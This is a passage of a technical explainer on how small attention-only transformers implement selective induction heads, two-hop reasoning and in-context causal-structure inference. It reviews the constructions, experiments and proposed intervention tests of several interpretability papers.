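$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)^2-q(s)^2}{p(s)+q(s)} = \sum_s \bigl(p(s)-q(s)\bigr) = 0.$$

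The sum for the true lag therefore stays the same if $q(s)^2$ replaces $p(s)^2$ in the numerator, or if the average of the two does. Using the average and subtracting the sum for the other lag leaves

$$\frac12\sum_s\frac{p(s)^2+q(s)^2}{p(s)+q(s)} - \sum_s\frac{p(s)\,q(s)}{p(s)+q(s)} = \frac12\sum_s\frac{\bigl(p(s)-q(s)\bigr)^2}{p(s)+q(s)} \ge 0.$$

The true lag therefore does at least as well as the other lag for every pair of tokens, and so also on average over all pairs. The published proof ends with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead of the squared form used here, which also shows the size of the margin. The margin is zero only when the two rows are identical, in which case both lags make the same prediction anyway.

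### How sharp the choice must be

In the running example, the lead is 0.64 when the tokens at the two lags differ and zero when they are equal. The tokens differ half the time if the true lag is 2 and a tenth of the time if it is 1, so the average lead is 0.32 in the first case and 0.064 in the second.

These leads do not grow with the sequence, because the circuit works with averages. Under Bayes' rule the weight of the true lag approaches 1, but in the circuit it settles at a value that depends on $\beta$:

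| True lag | Average lead | Weight of the true lag at $\beta=10$ | At $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.961 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.655 | 0.998 |

With $\beta=10$ and a true lag of 1, the circuit would still give the wrong lag a third of the weight after a million tokens. It therefore converges to the maximum likelihood prediction only if $\beta$ is large and the sequence is long. D'Angelo and colleagues evaluated the formula for lags 1, 2 and 3 with $\beta$ from 1 to 100, and it matched maximum likelihood at the high end of that range.

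A large $\beta$ makes the circuit put too much weight on one lag early in the sequence. At position 6 of the example, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and Bayes' rule gives lag 2 a weight of 0.9. The circuit gives it 0.881 at $\beta=10$, but almost 1 at $\beta=100$, after a single informative token. A network with one fixed $\beta$ therefore has to trade accuracy in short contexts against accuracy in long ones.

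### More than two lags

A third lag makes the claim harder to prove, because its token also enters the denominator. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, and that the rows for the three candidates are (0.5, 0.5) for the true lag, (0.2, 0.8) for the second and (0.9, 0.1) for the third. The expected normalised probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1.6}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1.4}\approx 0.335$$

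for the true lag, but

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{1.6}+\frac{0.5\times0.8}{1.4}\approx 0.348$$

for the second. The third row inflates the denominator for the first outcome, which is the one where the true lag does better than the second. For this combination of tokens, then, a wrong lag is ahead. The claim can hold only if other combinations make up for it, and a proof has to take account of how often each one occurs.

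If the tokens at the candidate lags are independent of each other, this works out. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the next token given the tokens at the true lag and at a wrong one, and let $D$ be the sum over all candidates. The expected lead of the wrong lag is an average of $a(b-a)/D$. Independent tokens from the same distribution can trade places without changing how likely the combination is, or what $D$ is. Averaging the expression with its swapped version gives

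$$\frac{a(b-a)+b(a-b)}{2D} = -\frac{(a-b)^2}{2D} \le 0,$$

so the wrong lag cannot be ahead. The published proof omits the minus sign in front of the square, a slip that does not affect the argument.

The proof's independence assumption holds when the candidate positions all belong to different interleaved chains. Two positions belong to the same chain only if their lags differ by a multiple of the true lag. This never happens with lags 3, 4 and 5, so the proof covers every sequence. With lags 1, 2 and 3, it covers only sequences whose true lag is 3. If the true lag is 2, for instance, the tokens one and three steps back come from the same chain.

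D'Angelo and colleagues also prove that the plain transition probability $P_{s_{i-k},s_i}$, without the denominator, is on average highest for the true lag, whatever the set of lags. But the network's softmax divides by the sum, so this result does not show that the true lag also has the highest average after normalization. They remark that similar techniques work for symmetric transition matrices and leave the general case open.

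They offer a numerical check instead of a proof. They picked 12 lags between 1 and 30, and 1,000 transition matrices with ten symbols. For each matrix and each true lag, they generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens and averaged the normalised probabilities at the last token. The true lag always had the highest average, by roughly 0.02 to 0.035 over the next highest. This lead is substantial, since an equal split among 12 lags would give each about 0.083. The check makes a counterexample among typical matrices unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about matrices with a special structure, such as nearly deterministic ones.

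The check also suggests that more lags require a larger $\beta$. If the true lag's score is 0.02 higher than those of 11 other lags, $\beta=100$ guarantees it only about 40% of the weight.

### Fewer heads and other sets of lags

The construction still works with a single second-layer head, but that head attends to only one position in $K$. With 128 tokens and lags 1, 2 and 3, it uses 42 of the 125 available comparisons. The network therefore needs a context about three times as long to identify the lag equally well.

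If the lags are not consecutive, the number of heads needed depends on the gaps between them. Two positions collide in some slot when the distance between them equals the difference between two candidate lags. For lags 1 and 3, only positions two apart collide, so a head can attend to two neighbouring positions, skip the next two, and repeat. At position 10, one head attends to 10, 9, 6 and 5, and the other to 8, 7 and 4. For lags 1, 3 and 4, positions one, two or three apart collide. Each head can then use only every fourth position, so three lags require four heads. D'Angelo and colleagues give no general formula for the smallest number of heads, but it lies between the number of lags and the number of integers from the smallest lag to the largest.

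Two lags are a special case in which one head loses nothing. The same second-layer head operates at every position, so at position 8 of the running example it has pooled positions 8, 6 and 4, and at position 7 it has pooled positions 7, 5 and 3. The two candidate positions together already contain all the evidence. The third layer can use it by taking the pooled values from the keys instead of the query, which makes this K-composition. Each candidate's score is the average for its own lag minus the average for the other one:

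$$\text{position 8: } 0.233-0.767 = -0.533, \qquad \text{position 7: } 0.633-0.367 = 0.267$$

The difference is 0.8, the same as between the two-head sums of 1.4 and 0.6. A softmax over two candidates depends only on the difference between their scores, so lag 2 again gets a weight of 0.982 when the difference is multiplied by 5.

With only two lags, even the uniform average that seemed to mix everything up is enough to recover the weights. If one head attends evenly to positions 3 to 8, the average slot number, weighted by the values in the slots, is 3.8. The average position is 5.5, so the average lag is 1.7. Since the only lags are 1 and 2, their weights must be 0.3 and 0.7. A third-layer score can use the average slot number directly, because it is a weighted sum of the stored values. With three lags this method fails, because an average of 2 could come from lag 2 alone or from an even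 split between lags 1 and 3.

The model needs several heads because it uses absolute positions as labels. In their later model, D'Angelo and Flammarion kept the first layer's computation but attached a one-hot code to each copied vector to mark its distance from the current token. The value for lag $k$ is then always stored in slot $k$, wherever in the sequence the comparison was made, so a single second-layer head can average over all positions for any number of lags.

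## What trained three-layer networks were found to do

The construction shows that three attention layers can solve the task. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks from scratch and compared them with the construction to find out whether training leads to the same solution.

### The experiments

The experiments used five symbols and sequences of 128 tokens, and showed no differences with other alphabet sizes. Each training step used a new batch of 256 sequences, so a network could not succeed by memorising sequences, though it could still memorise the transition matrix. The training loss was the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the actual next token. The optimiser was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate of 0.001.

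Half of the comparison concerned disentangled transformers, which have the same architecture as the construction. The other half concerned standard attention-only transformers with a residual stream of 64 or 128 numbers. There were four sets of lags:

| Possible lags | Second-layer heads the construction needs to use all the evidence | What the set tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | the basic case |
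| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | more lags |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | gaps between lags |
| 1, 3 | 1 | the special solution for two lags |

D'Angelo and colleagues plotted the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the networks' predictions from the true next-token distribution at each position, which shows how quickly a network improves as it reads more of the sequence. They plotted the same curve for the construction, Bayesian model averaging and the maximum likelihood prediction.

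### Predictions

The construction and the trained networks of both designs matched maximum likelihood when they had the number of heads listed in the table. The trained networks could not have done this by counting whole contexts, which would still produce large errors after 128 tokens. They must have stored the transition matrix and used the context to work out the lag.

The predictions are much weaker evidence of how the networks determined the lag, because in a long context, a network that added log-probabilities would make nearly the same predictions as one that averaged normalised transition probabilities.

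Short contexts are more informative, and one result there, with lags 1 and 3, was closer to Bayesian averaging than to maximum likelihood. The construction uses a sharpness of $\beta = 100$, so it selects one lag almost immediately. The trained networks may have learned a smaller $\beta$ for this task, or their attention may have sharpened as the context grew. The error curves fit either explanation.

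### Attention maps

D'Angelo and colleagues also compared the trained networks' attention maps with the construction's for another set of lags, 3, 5 and 7, on a sequence whose true lag was 3. In the construction, the first layer's map has three diagonal stripes, because every token attends to the tokens three, five and seven steps back. The third layer's map has a single stripe two steps back, because the token there determines the next one. In both designs, the trained networks' maps for these two layers were nearly identical to the construction's.

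The weights within the stripes varied with the tokens, and D'Angelo and colleagues report that the first layer's attention entries were proportional to $\log P$. This is good evidence that the layer uses the stored transition matrix to compare each token with its candidates. The stripes alone would show only that the layer had learned which lags are possible.

The similarity between the maps is weaker evidence that the layer computes exactly the normalised transition probability. A network whose scores were twice $\log P$ would put weights of 0.012 and 0.988 on two candidates where the construction puts 0.1 and 0.9. The two maps would look much alike, although the network would be adding up a different quantity. D'Angelo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and gave no numerical measure of their similarity. In later work on a related task, D'Angelo and Flammarion did measure how far the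 first layer's weights were from the true matrix.

Further maps show the same trained network on sequences with different true lags. For lags 1, 2 and 3, and again for 1, 3 and 4, the stripe in the third layer moved to the position that matched the true lag. The weights were the same, so the context must have determined where the head attended, but the maps do not show which information in the context was responsible.

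### The number of heads

With lags 1 to 5, the construction needs five second-layer heads to use all the evidence, so accuracy should stop improving beyond five. D'Angelo and colleagues trained standard networks with one to seven heads in that layer. The error fell towards the maximum likelihood curve as the number of heads rose to five, and a sixth and seventh head brought no further improvement. Extra layers didn't help either, and two-layer networks failed at the task.

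The improvement stopped at five heads, as the construction had predicted. This is more informative than the fact that it stopped at all, since a network that already matches maximum likelihood has little left to gain. However, D'Angelo and colleagues report no repeated runs from different random starting weights, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between, say, four and five heads was due to chance.

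The result also fits any other method that needs one head per lag. Testing lags 1, 3 and 4 could distinguish the explanations, because the construction needs four heads for these three lags. If trained networks avoid mixing evidence in the same way, a fourth head should still help. D'Angelo and colleagues varied the number of heads systematically only for lags 1 to 5, for which both explanations predict that five heads are needed.

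Another test would be to change the position encoding. D'Angelo and Flammarion's construction uses relative positions, and a single head is enough. If trained networks need extra heads only because they use absolute positions, the extra heads should stop helping when the networks use relative positions.

### The second layer

The second layer fits the construction least well. In their text, D'Angelo and colleagues describe its trained maps as slightly different from the constructed ones, but in a figure caption they describe the two as highly similar. The trained maps have the diagonal stripes the construction predicts, but in a somewhat different arrangement.

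D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that several arrangements would work equally well in this layer. With lags 3, 5 and 7, for example, a head that attends to two positions mixes their evidence if they are two or four apart, since those are the differences between the lags. A head can avoid this by attending to every third position, or by attending to two neighbouring positions, skipping four, and repeating. With either pattern, three heads cover the whole sequence without mixing evidence. A trained network could therefore follow the same principle as the construction and still produce a different attention map.

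This doesn't explain the networks with too few heads. With lags 1, 2 and 3, trained networks with a single second-layer head made smaller errors than the one-head construction, so they must have used the evidence more efficiently, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how.

Their solution for two lags suggests that the third layer might use the totals stored at the candidates for copying, as well as those at the current position. When the network is about to predict token 11, the candidates are positions 10, 9 and 8. A single head that attends to every third position pools positions 10, 7 and 4 when it operates at position 10, positions 9 and 6 at position 9, and positions 8 and 5 at position 8. Together, the candidates hold all the evidence, so a third layer that used their totals would have more evidence than the one-head construction. It is unknown whether trained networks do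 this.

The same puzzle arose with five lags and one, two or three heads. The first and third layers still had the expected patterns, but the second seemed to superpose information, storing several quantities in overlapping directions of the residual stream. D'Angelo and colleagues write that they "could not yet interpret" this mechanism.

A residual stream of only 64 numbers was also enough for standard networks on sequences of 128 positions, even though the construction gives every position its own slot. For lags 1, 2 and 3, the blocks that the construction uses take up about 650 numbers.

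Part of this saving is easy to explain, because the third layer needs only each head's total for each lag. Two slots per head would be enough in the running example with lags 1 and 2. A network with $K$ consecutive lags could label positions with a code that repeats every $K$ steps and keep only $K$ totals per head, though it would also need a compact way to recognise which positions are candidates. If trained networks used such a code, their position vectors should contain a component that repeats every $K$ positions, which would be simple to check.

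### How far the evidence goes

The experiments are strong evidence that trained three-layer networks infer the lag from the context and then attend to the token at that lag. They also support the claim that the first layer compares tokens using the stored matrix. This behavior is close to the broad definition of a selective induction head.

The evidence for the construction's specific algorithm, which averages evenly in the second layer, is weaker. The conference version of the paper states that standard transformers also implement the construction, while another version states only that they can. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, but it still doesn't explain how a network with 64 numbers stores what it needs.

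Neither the main text nor the appendices report any intervention on a trained network, such as ablation or activation patching. The paper does compare networks trained with different numbers of heads, but each network can learn a different solution, so the comparison cannot show what any one network does with the values it has computed.

### A proposed test for each layer

The three tests below are a proposal, not experiments that D'Angelo and colleagues ran. They use the running example, A A A A B A B A, in which the construction favours lag 2 and copies the B at position 7. The table gives the results that the two-head construction predicts with $\beta=10$:

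| Intervention | Third-layer attention to position 7 | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.886 |
| Swap the first layer's two weights at position 6 | 0.791 | 0.733 |
| Replace the second layer's output at position 8 with that from A A B B A A B B | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Force the third layer to attend only to position 8 | 0 | 0.1 |

Patching the first layer to swap its weights of 0.1 and 0.9 at position 6 turns one piece of evidence for lag 2 into evidence for lag 1. The average for lag 1 should rise from 0.3 to 0.433, and the average for lag 2 should fall from 0.7 to 0.567. Position 6 is a good choice because it is neither the current position nor a candidate for copying, so in the construction the change can affect the prediction only through the second layer.

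Making the same swap at position 7 or 8 should change the third layer's scores by the same amount, because the second layer is supposed to weight all positions equally. A larger effect at recent positions would mean that the network gives more weight to recent evidence. At position 5 both weights are 0.5, so a swap should not change the scores.

In a real network, the effect on the prediction may be too small to see. With 128 tokens and $\beta=100$, one such swap would change the difference between the two third-layer scores by only about 1.3, which hardly affects the prediction if one lag already scores much higher than the other. The experimenter should therefore measure the scores before the softmax.

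**Exchanging the pooled evidence.** The second test uses the second layer's output from a sequence with a different lag. In A A B B A A B B, the averages are 0.7 for lag 1 and 0.3 for lag 2, the reverse of those in the running example. If an experimenter inserts this output at position 8 of the running example, the third layer should switch to lag 1 and copy the token at position 8, which is A.

A prediction of A from the patched network would be revealing, because the network predicts B on both original sequences. On the second sequence, lag 1 points to the B at position 8. Only a network that combines the lag from one sequence with the tokens of the other should predict A. If the patched network still predicted B, the second layer's output might contain a prediction of the next token instead of evidence about the lag, or the third layer might get its evidence elsewhere.

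The test would not require knowing how the second layer stores its evidence, so it would also work on the networks with too few heads. Changing only the third layer's queries, and then only its keys, would show whether the evidence enters from the current position or from the candidates. As a control, the experimenter could take the output from another sequence with lag 2, which should leave the choice of lag unchanged. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the swap itself disrupts the network.

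**Forcing the third layer's attention.** In the third test, the experimenter overwrites the third layer's attention weights so that the layer attends to a single position. According to the construction, the prediction should then depend only on the token at that position. Forcing attention to position 8 should give B a probability of 0.1, and forcing it to position 7 should give 0.9. Position 5 should also give 0.9 because it too holds a B, even though it is not a candidate under either lag. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning (2025)* describes a related manipulation of attention in much larger models, which blocks specific induction patterns.

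If the prediction did not follow the forced choice, the network would have to be using another path to the output. It could, for example, be using the blend of tokens that the first layer copies, which the construction does not use.

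## 2025: two-step reasoning in three layers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out another three-layer solution, for two-hop reasoning. The prompt contains the facts "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", mixed with similar facts about other symbols, and the network must answer C when asked about A. As in the selective induction head, the second layer collects information at the last position that determines where the third layer attends, but here that information is a single symbol instead of a total for each lag.

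### Five chains and a question

Each sequence contains five chains, each with a source, a bridge and an end. A chain appears as two pairs, first the source then the bridge, and later the bridge then the end. Pairs from other chains can come between them. The ten pairs make 20 tokens, and a start token, a query (one of the five sources) and the answer bring the total to 23. The symbols come from an alphabet of 30 and change roles at random from sequence to sequence, so the network cannot memorise which symbol leads to which.

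A shorter sequence with two chains, A to B to C and D to E to F, shows what the network has to do:

A B D E B C E F A

The last A is the query and the correct answer is C. An ordinary induction head would predict B, because B followed A earlier. The network also has to identify where each pair begins, since D comes right after the first B but belongs to a different chain. Guo and colleagues call the first symbol of a pair the parent and the second the child. Parents and children alternate, so the position vectors are enough to tell them apart.

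The network had one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, MLPs and layer normalisation. Guo and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps on fresh batches of 512 sequences and got consistent results with different random seeds. Skipping all the MLPs hardly changed its accuracy at step 400 or at the end of training. The attention heads therefore perform nearly all the computation the task needs, although the network is not strictly attention-only.

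### One link per layer

In the first layer of the trained network, each child attends to its parent by position and stores a copy of it. In the example, leaving out the start token, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | D | E | B | C | E | F | A |
| Stored parent | – | A | – | D | – | B | – | E | – |

In the second layer, the A at position 9 attends to position 2, which has a stored A, and copies the token there, B. In the third layer, position 9 uses this B as its query, attends to the stored B at position 6 and copies C to the output. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. The second layer works like an ordinary induction head, through K-composition. In the third layer, the query comes from the second layer and the key from the first.

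This works only if the first layer treats parents and children differently. If every position stored the token before it, the D at position 3 would also hold a B, and the third layer would split its attention between C and D. The third layer could avoid this by ignoring parent positions, but it would need position information too.

The evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from attention maps at step 10,000. These maps are more informative than usual because, with one head per layer and idle MLPs, information can reach the last position only through three attention patterns. Guo and colleagues also compared the vectors that the heads move with the token embeddings. The similarity was below $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06, their baseline for two random vectors. The copied symbols therefore occupy their own directions in the residual stream, as they do by design in a disentangled transformer.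 However, the team removed only the MLPs from the network, so nobody has shown by intervention that the third layer depends on the bridge collected by the second.

### Guessing among the ends

The network learned this mechanism abruptly. By about step 400, it gave all five ends roughly the same probability, so it had learned which symbols were ends but not which one belonged to the query. Its accuracy jumped around step 800, and it soon answered almost perfectly.

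Even guessing among the ends takes some computation, because the network has to rule out the bridges, which also occur as children. According to Guo and colleagues, at step 400 each child attends equally to all the parents before it in the second layer, and the query attends equally to all the children in the third. The vector taken from each child raises that child's logit and lowers the logits of the parents before it. Ends keep their gain because they occur only as children, while bridges also occur as parents and lose logit there.

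For simplicity, suppose that each child raises its own logit by 10 and lowers that of every earlier parent by 10. The example then gives:

| Vector taken from | Effect on B | Effect on E | Effect on C | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (position 2) | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (position 4) | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| C (position 6) | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| F (position 8) | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Average | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

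C and F tie for the highest logit. The sources A and D occur before the query only as parents, so their logits fall even further.

To check for this pattern, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's output matrix directly to an intermediate vector. They applied it to the vectors that the third layer takes from the ends:

| Training step | Logit of bridges before the end | Logit of the end itself | Logit of bridges after the end |
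|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 400 | −1.55 | 7.14 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | −4.80 | 11.50 | −0.05 |

The ends lower the logits only of bridges that came before them, so the effect depends on the context rather than on the symbols alone. If bridges raise their own logits about as much as ends do, one end at step 400 lowers a bridge's logit too little to cancel its gain, and several losses would have to add up. In a sequence with five chains, an average of 3.7 children come after a bridge's second occurrence. If each subtracted 1.55, the bridge would lose about 5.7, which is most of its assumed gain of 7.14. This is a rough estimate, because the logit lens rescales each vector separately.

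The effect was three times as strong at step 2,000, long after the network had stopped guessing, so the figures alone cannot show that this suppression produces the guesses. Removing the second layer's output at the child positions would test this directly. At step 400, the removal should make the bridges more likely answers. At step 10,000, it should change nothing, because the sequential query mechanism uses the second layer only at the last position.

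Guo and colleagues give two different accounts of the first layer at step 400. In the main text, they say it already copies parents, but when they describe the attention maps, they say every token attends evenly to all earlier ones. Even attention is plausible because the guessing mechanism only needs to distinguish parents from children, and their positions are enough for that.

### A model with three parameters

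Guo and colleagues proposed that the guessing mechanism causes the slow early phase of training and the sequential query mechanism causes the abrupt change. To test this, they built a much simpler model with only the sequential query mechanism. They followed the approach of *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, which had reduced an induction head to two parameters.

Let $S(u,M)$ be the attention that a position gets if its score is $u$ and $M$ other positions have a score of zero:

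$$S(u,M)=\frac{e^u}{e^u+M}$$

For a sequence of about $2N$ positions, the three layers then become

$$w_1=S(\alpha,\,N),\qquad w_2=S(\beta\,w_1,\,2N),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma\,w_1w_2,\,2N).$$

Here $w_1$ is how strongly a child stores its parent, $w_2$ is how strongly the query collects the right bridge, and $w_3$ is how strongly the query attends to the right end. The loss is $-\log S(30\,w_3,\,V)$, where $V$ is the number of symbols and the constant 30 sets how strongly an end raises its own logit. Gradient descent adjusts only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

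The equations show why learning starts slowly. The third layer's attention responds to $\gamma$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial w_3}{\partial\gamma}=w_1w_2\,w_3(1-w_3),$$

which is tiny while all three weights are small. At $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=0$, the other two parameters have no gradient at all, because $\gamma$ multiplies everything they affect. Once $\gamma$ has grown a little, the other two start to grow as well, which in turn speeds up $\gamma$.

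In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps. Then all three parameters rose together and the loss dropped. The transformer's loss, by contrast, started to fall during the first 400 steps, while the model learned to guess. Guo and colleagues concluded that both their hypotheses were correct.

The simulation supports the hypothesis about the abrupt change fairly well, because it shows that the sequential query mechanism can produce such a change without any earlier guessing. It supports the other hypothesis less well. The simulated model had no way to guess, so it could not have had a guessing phase, and its flat start shows only that the sequential query mechanism does not explain the early progress. Any other mechanism missing from the model could explain that progress equally well as the one Guo and colleagues describe.

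The simulation also does not show whether guessing helps the network reach its final solution. In the simulation, attending to an end strongly raises that end's logit from the start. The transformer had to learn this, and the logit-lens figures show that it had largely done so by step 400. The guessing phase may therefore have prepared the third layer for its later role. The timing of the two jumps cannot settle the question, because the simulation used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and the transformer used Adam with a rate of 0.0003.

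### The double induction head

The sequential query mechanism follows one link per layer after the first, so a chain of $k$ links takes $k+1$ layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had already shown that a related task needs far fewer layers. In that task, each hop goes from a symbol to whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. For example, the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop gives b. The last b before that b is followed by c, so the second hop gives c.

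A network can follow many such links at once. Each position first retrieves the position one hop away. Copying that position's result then gives the position two hops away, and another round gives the one four hops away. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers with one head each are enough for $k$ hops, and that the width does not have to grow with the sequence length. Their proof allows the network to apply any function at each position separately.

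Guo and colleagues adapted this idea to their own task and called the result a double induction head. It has the same first layer as the sequential query mechanism. The other two layers treat the example differently:

| | Sequential query | Double induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | The A at position 9 finds the stored A at position 2 and copies B | The C at position 6 uses its stored B to find the B at position 2, and copies the A stored there; F copies D in the same way |
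| Layer 3 | Position 9 uses B to find the stored B at position 6, and copies C | Position 9 uses A to find the A now stored at position 6, and copies C |

The double induction head connects every end to its source before it uses the query. It can do this only if the source's pair comes first, because the causal mask prevents an end from attending to later positions. The sequential query mechanism would work with the pairs in either order. The source's pair always came first in the training data, so either mechanism could have worked there.

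The attention maps favour the sequential design because the last position attends to the bridge in the second layer, a step that a double induction head doesn't require. The ablation proposed above would be a stronger test, because a double induction head could not find the correct end without the second layer's output at the child positions.

Guo and colleagues stress that the network did not learn the design that theory considers the most economical. With two hops, though, that design saves no layers:

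| Number of hops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers for one link at a time | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Layers in Sanford and colleagues' design | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The result shows which of two solutions training found when both needed the same number of layers. Training might still find the one that needs fewer layers for longer chains if the network were too shallow for the other. Sanford and colleagues had trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops. Four layers did well on up to 4 hops, five on up to 8 and six on up to 16. A six-layer network that followed one link per layer would manage only five hops. The attention maps also matched the intermediate results of the logarithmic design. Networks can evidently learn to combine links in parallel, at least on that task and when they have too few layers to follow the links one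 at a time.

Sanford and colleagues proved that the depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$, but their proof relies on a conjecture. The conjecture is that computers each holding a small part of a graph need about $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size. The proof also assumes that $k$ grows as a power of the sequence length and that the transformer is narrow compared with $k$, so it gives no minimum depth for two hops and does not settle whether a still shallower design exists.

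The saving also depends on having all the links in the prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four hops, where the models had to store the facts in their weights. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. The depth needed probably differs because the question leaves out the intermediate symbols, so the network has no separate positions at which to combine later links while it is still looking up the first.

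### Checks on large language models

Guo and colleagues also tested whether pretrained language models guess the way the small network did at step 400. They wrote two-hop prompts about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. When the prompt contained a second, irrelevant chain, the probability Llama2-7B gave the right answer fell by half. With up to five chains, that probability stayed close to the average probability it gave the end of an irrelevant chain.

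They then predicted that a model trained to ignore one irrelevant chain would also ignore several, because the sequential query mechanism works for any number of chains. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each. The fine-tuned model assigned a high probability to the right answer even when the prompt contained five chains in total.

These are tests of behaviour, and other mechanisms could explain the results. In the biology prompts, every end follows the word "family", and the question ends with "is classified under the family". An ordinary induction head that attended to whatever had followed "family" earlier would divide its attention evenly among the ends, without any cancelling of bridges. A double induction head could also handle extra chains after fine-tuning, so the successful prediction does not distinguish it from the sequential query mechanism.

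With one irrelevant chain, three other pretrained models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, gave probabilities similar to those of Llama2-7B. With more chains, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did better and OLMo-7B did worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the stronger models are close to the abrupt change seen in the small network, but a comparison between finished models cannot show how any of them changed during training.

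Newer models are much better at two-hop questions about facts learned in training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Those questions require a model to retrieve each link from its weights, so these results do not show how it would combine links given in a prompt.

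## When two layers are enough

The three steps of the selective induction head do not necessarily need three layers, because a single attention score can carry out more than one of them. This holds even though the network needs comparisons before it can total them, and totals before it can choose. That order seems as strict as the one in two-hop reasoning, where the second lookup can't start until the first has found the bridge.

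### The two-layer networks that failed

D'Angelo and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on lags 1, 2 and 3, with either one or three heads in each layer. None of the four combinations solved the task. Networks with more than three layers did no better than those with three, which is unsurprising because three layers already matched maximum likelihood. Extra depth did help on the related task of D'Angelo and Flammarion, where several lags are active in the same sequence and the network must estimate the weight of each.

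The two-layer networks failed to learn the task in training, but this does not prove that two layers are too few. By contrast, Sanford and colleagues proved that small one-layer networks cannot solve the induction task with any setting of the weights. The two-layer experiment covered only four architectures, one training procedure and sequences of 128 tokens. The networks may have had too few heads, or gradient descent may have missed a solution.

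A two-layer network with three first-layer heads can, in one sense, solve the task by counting whole contexts, but it would need sequences much longer than 128 tokens to predict well. It is harder for two layers to infer the lag efficiently using the stored transition matrix.

### Evidence from several examples

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar problem with two layers. Each prompt contains several example sequences of equal length, followed by one more sequence to predict. Every position after the first has one parent, drawn at random from the earlier positions. The parent's token selects a row of a transition matrix $P$, and the position's own token is sampled from that row. The parents are the same in all sequences of a prompt but change from prompt to prompt. The matrix never changes, so the network can store it.

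Suppose there are two symbols, each token repeats its parent's with probability 0.9, and the network has to find the parent of position 3:

| Example | Tokens | Probability of the third token if its parent is position 1 | If its parent is position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | B B B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | B A B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | | 0.729 | 0.009 |

The odds are 81 to 1 in favor of position 1. If the new sequence starts with A B, Bayesian model averaging gives A a probability of about 0.89 at position 3.

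In the two-layer construction, the first layer has one head per example. At position $h$ of the new sequence, head $l$ attends by position alone to place $h$ in example $l$ and copies the token there, $x^l_h$. Each position of the new sequence then holds a list of the tokens that occupied the same place in the examples. The second layer compares the list at position $h$ with the list at each earlier position $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

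$$\text{score}_{hj} = \sum_{l} e_{x^l_j}^\top\, W\, e_{x^l_h} = \sum_{l} \log P_{x^l_j,\,x^l_h} \qquad\text{when } W=\log P$$

This is the log-likelihood that $j$ is the parent of $h$. The softmax turns these scores into the Bayesian weights, and the head copies tokens from the new sequence in those proportions.

Pooling needs no separate layer because a dot product is already a sum. The first layer only fetches the tokens, and the second compares, pools andselects within one attention operation. The two-layer circuit also preserves the logarithms until they are added, unlike the three-layer circuit.

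Wei and colleagues proved that the second layer's attention weights converge to the exact Bayesian weights as the first layer's attention becomes sharper. If the number of examples also grows and no transition is too improbable, the prediction converges to the true distribution. With few examples, the prediction can differ slightly from the Bayesian average even if the attention weights are exact, because the network applies a softmax after the output matrix.

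On average, each example favours the true parent over another candidate by the divergence between the rows of $P$ for their two tokens, whatever tokens the remaining candidates hold. The same is true of the exact Bayesian weights on the lags. The proof that the true parent wins therefore does not depend on an unproved claim like the one D'Angelo and colleagues needed for more than two lags.

### What the trained networks learned

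In the main experiment, each prompt had ten examples of ten tokens each, drawn from an alphabet of five symbols. The network had ten heads in the first layer and one in the second. After 1,024 training steps, the second layer attended mostly to the true parents. Seven first-layer heads had learned to copy from the same place in an example, while the other three had no such pattern.

The network still fell well short of Bayesian averaging. Wei and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the attention on the true parent, averaged over positions. The network ended at 0.95, compared with 0.35 for the Bayesian weights. These values correspond to typical weights of about 0.4 and 0.7 on the true parent. The three idle heads may explain part of the gap. If each working head copies from one example, the network uses evidence from at most seven of the ten examples.

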